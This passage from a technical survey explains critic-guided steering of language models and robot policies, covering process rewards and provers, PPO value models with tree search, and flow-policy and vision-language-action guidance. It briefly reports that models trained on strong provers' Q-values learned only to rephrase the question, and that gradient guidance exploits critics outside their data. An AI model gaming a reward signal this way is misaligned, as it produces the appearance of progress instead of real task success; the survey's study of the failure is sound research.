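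When success is rare, the prover's success rate is about KQ, so tilting with it is like steering K times as strongly. A large K makes the prover's success rate nearly the same for every step when success is common. At any one prefix, this kind of prover ranks steps in the same order as the base policy's Q, so the earlier guarantee that steering can't lower the mean reward still holds if the values are exact. A different model may rank the steps differently, as in the counting problem.

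Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a small training update improves the base policy, assuming exact values. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the base policy's steps, and falls when they conflict with the base policy's advantages. Under these conditions, a weak prover can improve a stronger base policy.

The beam search tests of provers used Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. With the 2B model as the base policy, a prover with four attempts did better than provers with two or 32. When other models served as provers, the 9B model worked best for the 2B base and the 27B model worked best for the 9B base. For the 27B base, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model.

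Search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than reranking finished solutions. On the 9B model, it also used compute about eight times as efficiently as search with the base policy's Q alone. Part of this benefit may come simply from using advantages, because beam search compares steps from different prefixes. In one of the paper's illustrations, ranking by Q keeps a step that follows a promising prefix but lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and drops a step that follows a weaker prefix but raises it by 0.20.

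All these searches kept the base policy's Q in the score and used it to choose the final answer, so they are evidence for adding another policy's critic to the base policy's own, not for replacing it. When the prover is a different model, its critic is also trained on prefixes that the prover wrote, and the base policy's prefixes may differ from those.

Later theory supports using advantages instead of Q. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. For text, the telescoping sum behind the performance difference lemma shows why. The prover's advantages along a complete output add up to

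R − V_μ(prompt),

and V_μ(prompt) is the same for every output. Maximising the total therefore maximises the reward R, however weak or strong the prover is.

Adding up the prover's Q-values doesn't have this property. If a strong prover succeeds 90% of the time, each restatement of the question adds another 0.9 to the total. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on Q-values from strong provers, the resulting policies only rephrased the question.

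The theorem offers less protection when a rule compares one step at a time. In the counting problem, the strong model's advantage is higher for the generating function, so the rule favours that step. The weak model's later mistakes would lower the total, but they come after the rule has chosen. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a related condition, which requires the cumulative process rewards to rank actions consistently with the final outcome. If the rewards reverse the order of two actions, maximising them leads to a worse outcome, and if the rewards are tied, the worse action may be chosen.

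### The value model left over from PPO

The critic that PPO trains alongside a policy is much more closely matched to the model it steers. Its target also includes a charge for later KL divergence from the original model. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu and colleagues combine the trained policy and its critic in Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead before committing to each token. From prefix s, the search follows the token with the highest value of

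Q(s,a) + c π(a|s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where π is the PPO policy, N counts earlier visits and c sets how much to explore. The second term favours tokens that the policy considers likely but the search has seldom tried. On reaching a new prefix, the search scores it with the critic and averages the result into the values of the choices that led there. After a set number of rounds, it picks the next token according to how often it visited each candidate.

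They tested this on GPT-2 Large, trained with PPO to continue negative prompts in a positive tone for up to 20 tokens. They measured perplexity with a separate language model, and lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best of 50, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best of 50, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
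| Critic used token by token | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.7% | 3.42 |

Tree search worked better with the critic than with the reward model, which was trained to judge finished text. The critic can judge partial text and was also trained on the policy it steers, but the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage helped. Testing the second advantage would require a critic trained on another policy. The critic didn't help choose among finished outputs, perhaps because PPO doesn't train it to match the reward at the end of the text.

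Even with a closely matched critic, guidance without search lowered the reward. For a chatbot based on LLaMA-7B, the average reward was 1.72 with the PPO policy alone, 1.75 with tree search and 0.89 with the critic used token by token. Unlike tilting, however, the token-by-token method ignored the policy's preferences among its most likely tokens and sampled from them using only the critic's scores. Tree search kept those preferences and checked each choice several tokens ahead, but with 50 rounds per token it could take up to 100 times as long as ordinary sampling.

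## Steering continuous actions in diffusion models and robots

A language model's next token comes from a finite list, so a developer can score every candidate. A robot's action is usually a set of real numbers, such as joint angles or a grip force, so there are infinitely many possible actions and no program can score them all. The tilting rule still defines the guided policy, with π0(a|s) now a probability density, but it has to be approximated. One approximation draws several actions from the base policy and uses the critic's scores to choose among them. Another uses the critic's gradient, the direction in which its score rises fastest, to change an action while the model is generating it.

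### Leaving the data

Suppose a base policy draws a gripper's force a from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 98% of its actions are below 1. The true chance of success is 0.5 + 0.2a up to a = 1. Beyond that, the grip starts to crush the object, and the chance falls by 0.4 per unit of force until it reaches zero. The critic has learned the correct line up to a = 1 but extends it past that point, where it had almost no data.

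| Method | Success predicted by the critic | True success |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best of 8 candidates | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Best of 1,000 candidates | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Gradient, moving every action by 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gradient, moving every action by 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

A set of eight candidates includes a force above 2 only about once in 4,000 attempts, whereas shifting every action by 2 puts half of them above 2. The critic's slope is the same everywhere, so the gradient doesn't indicate where to stop. Reranking also fails if the base policy proposes enough candidates, because the best-scoring of 1,000 has a force of 1.62 on average.

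Taking logarithms in the tilting rule and differentiating gives

∇ log π1(a|s) = ∇ log π0(a|s) + ∇Q(s,a)/η.

The first term on the right pulls the action back towards common ones, and the second pushes it towards higher scores. In the example, the pull is −4a and the push is 0.2/η, so they balance at a = 0.05/η. This gives 0.5 at η = 0.1 and 2 at η = 0.025, so the two gradient rows in the table are exactly the tilted policies at those temperatures. Even following the rule perfectly with this critic can lead far outside the data. Choosing from a small number of candidates limits how far the action can move, and the rule itself has no such limit.

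That limit is a problem when good actions are rare. If a movement has ten independent parts and each must fall in the better half of its range, only one sample in 1,024 qualifies on average. A gradient can improve all ten parts at once.

### The value of an unfinished action

Many recent robot policies generate actions in the way that image generators make pictures. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a clean action remains. A flow model carries noise to an action along a learned velocity. During training it receives mixtures

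x_t = (1 − t) × noise + t × action,

and learns the average direction from noise to action at each mixture. Generation starts at t = 0 and follows the velocity to t = 1.

Gradient guidance has to adjust the points in between, but the critic learned from clean actions. A noisy action resembles a text prefix, because it can still turn into many different results. Its correct score is again a soft value,

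η log E[exp(Q(s,a)/η) | x_t],

where the average covers the clean actions that could lie behind x_t. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*, show that exact guidance follows the gradient of this quantity if the flow starts from Gaussian noise drawn independently of the action. The exponential average is appropriate here because the randomness belongs to the policy, unlike a lucky response from the robot's surroundings.

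The easiest shortcut is to apply the ordinary critic to the noisy action. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows this failing in a one-dimensional example with three clusters of actions. The critic's score is minus the squared distance to the best action, which is correct at every point on the line. Yet following its gradient at noisy points leads to a worse action, whatever the guidance strength. This is a target error, because the value of a noisy action differs from the value of a clean action with the same coordinates. A learned critic adds fitting error, because noisy inputs are unlike its training data.

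A developer could instead train a separate critic for each noise level, which is hard to do accurately, or run the remaining generation steps and differentiate through all of them. Zhou, Peng and colleagues found the second option expensive and very sensitive to small changes in the noisy action. Their own method, QGF (Q-Guided Flow), estimates the clean action with one large step,

â = x_t + (1 − t) × velocity,

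and adds the critic's gradient at â to the velocity. They report that it outperformed earlier methods that steer only at test time. They also found the single step more effective than running the full generation process, and suggest that this is because it ties the action less closely to the data. Such freedom helps only as far as the critic stays accurate.

The estimate â is an average, and averaging good actions can produce a bad one. Suppose the data show a robot passing an obstacle on the left or on the right equally often, with values of 0.5 and 0.9. At t = 0, the noise carries no information about the side, so â lies midway between the two actions and would send the robot into the obstacle. The correct soft value at η = 0.1 is 0.83, but the shortcut uses the critic's score for an action that never occurs in the data. The estimate becomes much better later in generation, once the noisy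 action has settled on one side.

In *VGFM*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) train a flow policy with a loss that includes the critic's score of the predicted clean actions. They assume that the critic's gradients are meaningful near the data, and argue that the predictions stay there because the loss also pulls them towards recorded actions. The obstacle example weakens this argument because the prediction with the lowest squared error can lie between two groups of recorded actions.

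### Exact and approximate guidance

Feng and colleagues also derive a method that needs no gradient. For a given noisy point, it draws complete samples from the model or the training data and weights each by how likely it is to produce that point and by the exponential of the critic's score for it. The guided velocity is the weighted average of the samples' velocities. This approaches exact guidance as the number of samples grows, and the critic scores only samples like those it was trained on.

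The gradient methods replace the soft value with the score of the estimated clean sample. The bound on the resulting error grows with the spread of clean samples that could have produced the noisy point and with the curvature of the exponentiated score. The approximation therefore works best when guidance is weak or generation is nearly finished.

They compared these methods on D4RL's nine locomotion datasets. A flow model generated 20-step plans, and a critic predicted their returns. The table shows average scores over five runs for two flow models, one of which was trained by pairing each plan with nearby noise.

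| Guidance | Standard flow | Flow with matched noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| Gradient at the estimated clean plan | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| The same, differentiated through the flow network | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Reweighted samples | 79.4 | 81.0 |

Reweighting beat the better gradient method by 3.6 and 3.3 points, each roughly two standard errors. Differentiating through the network helped here, whereas Zhou, Peng and colleagues got better results without it. One possible reason is that the extra term concentrates the guidance along directions where the data vary, which may matter more for a long plan than for a single action.

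The gradient methods produced plans with higher predicted returns than reweighting did, but their actual scores were lower on average. Feng and colleagues suggest that the gradients "cheat" the critic by finding plans unlike any in its training data. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't measure the critic's error on those plans. Guidance that was stronger than intended could also have raised the predictions.

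Reweighting lost its advantage on images. On restoring damaged 256-by-256-pixel photographs of faces, it scored about 9 or 10 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy, while every other method scored at least 22. A feasible number of samples almost never includes a face close enough to the damaged one.

### Guided rollouts as training data

*ReGuide*, which retrains robot policies on their own guided rollouts, uses a dynamics model for guidance instead of a critic of future reward. The model predicts the situation an action will lead to, and the gradient adjusts the action to bring that situation closer to those seen in successful demonstrations. *ReGuide* also splits each task into phases so that the guidance doesn't pull the robot towards the wrong stage.

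They also apply guidance only when the predicted situation's distance from the demonstrations falls between two limits. Below the lower limit, guidance might spoil a good action, and above the upper limit, the dynamics model is extrapolating. On the Transport task, guidance raised success by 1.4 percentage points with only the lower limit and by 4.4 with both. Each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the benefit of the upper limit is plausible but not firmly established. Applying the gradient at the estimated clean action gave 51.4% success, compared with 48.9% at the noisy action, which is similarly weak evidence of a benefit.

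The tests used four simulated manipulation tasks with few demonstrations. The researchers added the successful guided rollouts to the demonstrations and trained a new policy from scratch. For comparison, they trained other policies with the same number of unguided rollouts. The table reports results for the number of rollouts that worked best for the guided version.

| Task | Demonstrations | Added rollouts | Base policy | Guidance without retraining | Retrained, unguided rollouts | Retrained, guided rollouts |
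|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 15 | 15 | 49.2% | 50.1% | 57.6% | 67.6% |
| Square | 30 | 30 | 56.3% | 58.4% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Transport | 10 | 10 | 46.6% | 51.4% | 59.2% | 68.2% |

Guided rollouts outperformed unguided ones by 2.4 to 12.8 points at every dataset size tried. On a fourth task, Tool Hang, retraining on guided rollouts raised success from 3.1% to 16.6%, but the researchers didn't run the unguided comparison. Each rate averages 2,500 trials of one trained policy, so the small sampling errors don't include variation between training runs. The comparison is fair only if the unguided rollouts passed the same test of success.

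This experiment compares data for retraining a policy and does not measure a critic's accuracy. Guided rollouts can be useful even when the guidance is often wrong, because the researchers discard the rollouts that fail.

### Reranking a pretrained robot's actions

Critics have a more direct role in work on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An early study, *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024), trained one critic on about 175,000 recorded robot episodes and used it to rerank the actions of five existing policies. The training method, which is related to the conservative method CQL, aims to estimate the value of the best policy the data support. This target takes into account that the critic will also influence later actions.

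On a real robot arm, reranking raised the average success rate of the Octo-small-1.5 policy from 24% to 44% over six tasks. Its success at placing a mushroom on a cloth rose from 35% to 70%, as it stopped dropping the mushroom too early. Gains in simulation were mostly smaller.

| Policy | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-small | 27% | 34% |
| Octo-base | 17% | 18% |
| Octo-small-1.5 | 2% | 18% |
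| RT-1-X | 12% | 14% |
| OpenVLA | 24% | 27% |

Much of the improvement came from one task, lifting an eggplant over a barrier into a basket. Octo-small's success rate on that task rose from 49% to 84%, while its rate at putting a spoon on a towel fell from 52% to 46%.

In *OVOGO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared reranking with gradient guidance on a newer policy, π0.5. For each simulated task, they trained the critic on 100 rollouts of the unsteered policy and 50 demonstrations. The table shows success rates on three benchmarks, with standard deviations over three runs.

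| Method | RoboTwin | DexJoCo | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered policy | 60.7% | 27.5% | 71.4% |
| Best of 8 | 64.2% ± 2.0 | 29.7% ± 0.2 | 74.0% ± 1.9 |
| QGF | 63.3% ± 1.5 | 29.5% ± 0.5 | 72.3% ± 1.1 |
| Policy retrained with the critic | 68.2% ± 1.2 | 36.9% ± 1.0 | 78.4% ± 2.0 |

Reranking scored higher than QGF every time, but by at most 1.7 points, too little to establish a difference. On a real block-stacking task, the unsteered policy succeeded in 9 of 20 trials, reranking in 11 and QGF in 10, differences that are also too small to distinguish the methods. Retraining did best throughout. It used the critic's scores for fresh samples from the changing policy, but not the critic's gradients.

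The benefit of retraining depended heavily on how the critic was trained. A critic fitted only to recorded returns barely distinguished between nearby actions, and retraining with it left success on RoboTwin almost unchanged at 61.0%. The full critic also learned to rank recorded actions from successful episodes above disturbed copies of them, and retraining with it raised success to 68.2%. In the gripper example, such comparisons could teach the critic that very firm grips are worse, if the disturbances are large enough to produce them. Assuming that disturbed actions are worse seems reasonable, since adding small disturbances to the base policy's actions lowered its success from 60.7% to 56.1%, and doubling their size lowered it to 49.4%.

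The researchers also applied the same frozen critic to the retrained policy, and it still helped. Using it to choose the best of eight actions raised the policy's success rate on RoboTwin from 68.2% to 70.4%, a gain of 2.3 points compared with 3.5 for the original policy. The gain might be smaller because the critic was less accurate for the retrained policy, but a better policy also leaves less to correct.

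Success rates like these depend on both the critic's accuracy and the quality of the candidates. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a control that draws two actions and picks one at random. This reproduces the unsteered policy, so any gain over it must come from the verifier's choices. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) uses the test of single choices described earlier, in which the same policy continues after each candidate action.

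### Sampling more candidates

In Lin and colleagues' two-cube task, described earlier, success was highest when the critic chose among four candidates and lower when it chose among 32. Pretrained vision-language-action models mostly show diminishing returns from more candidates, though these results come from selection methods other than offline-trained critics. *PlanDiv* (2026) ranked candidates by their likelihood under the policy. Increasing the number of candidates from one to four added 0.15 to 0.21 completed tasks per sequence, while increasing it from four to eight added only 0.06 or 0.07. *PlanDiv* also cites results for another system, MG-Select, whose success rate was 48.1% with four candidates and 48.4% with 64.

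Even a perfect selector can't help if all the candidates fail. *Beyond Visual Quality* ran a robot policy 16 times from each of 720 simulated starting scenes. The share of scenes with at least one success rose from 64.3% with one run to 71.4% with four and 77.4% with 16. If every run had an independent 64.3% chance of success, two runs would have produced at least one success in 87% of scenes. Instead, the failures were concentrated in scenes the policy could rarely or never solve. These figures are for choosing between complete runs, so a critic that chose well at every step could do better by combining good actions from different runs.

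*PlanDiv* generates candidates from different plans to make them more varied. Suppose a robot's usual approach to a drawer succeeds 5% of the time and another approach succeeds 60% of the time. If the robot makes four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% when all four use the usual approach and 86% when two use each approach. The critic still has to identify the successful attempt, and it may have been trained on few examples of the less common approach.
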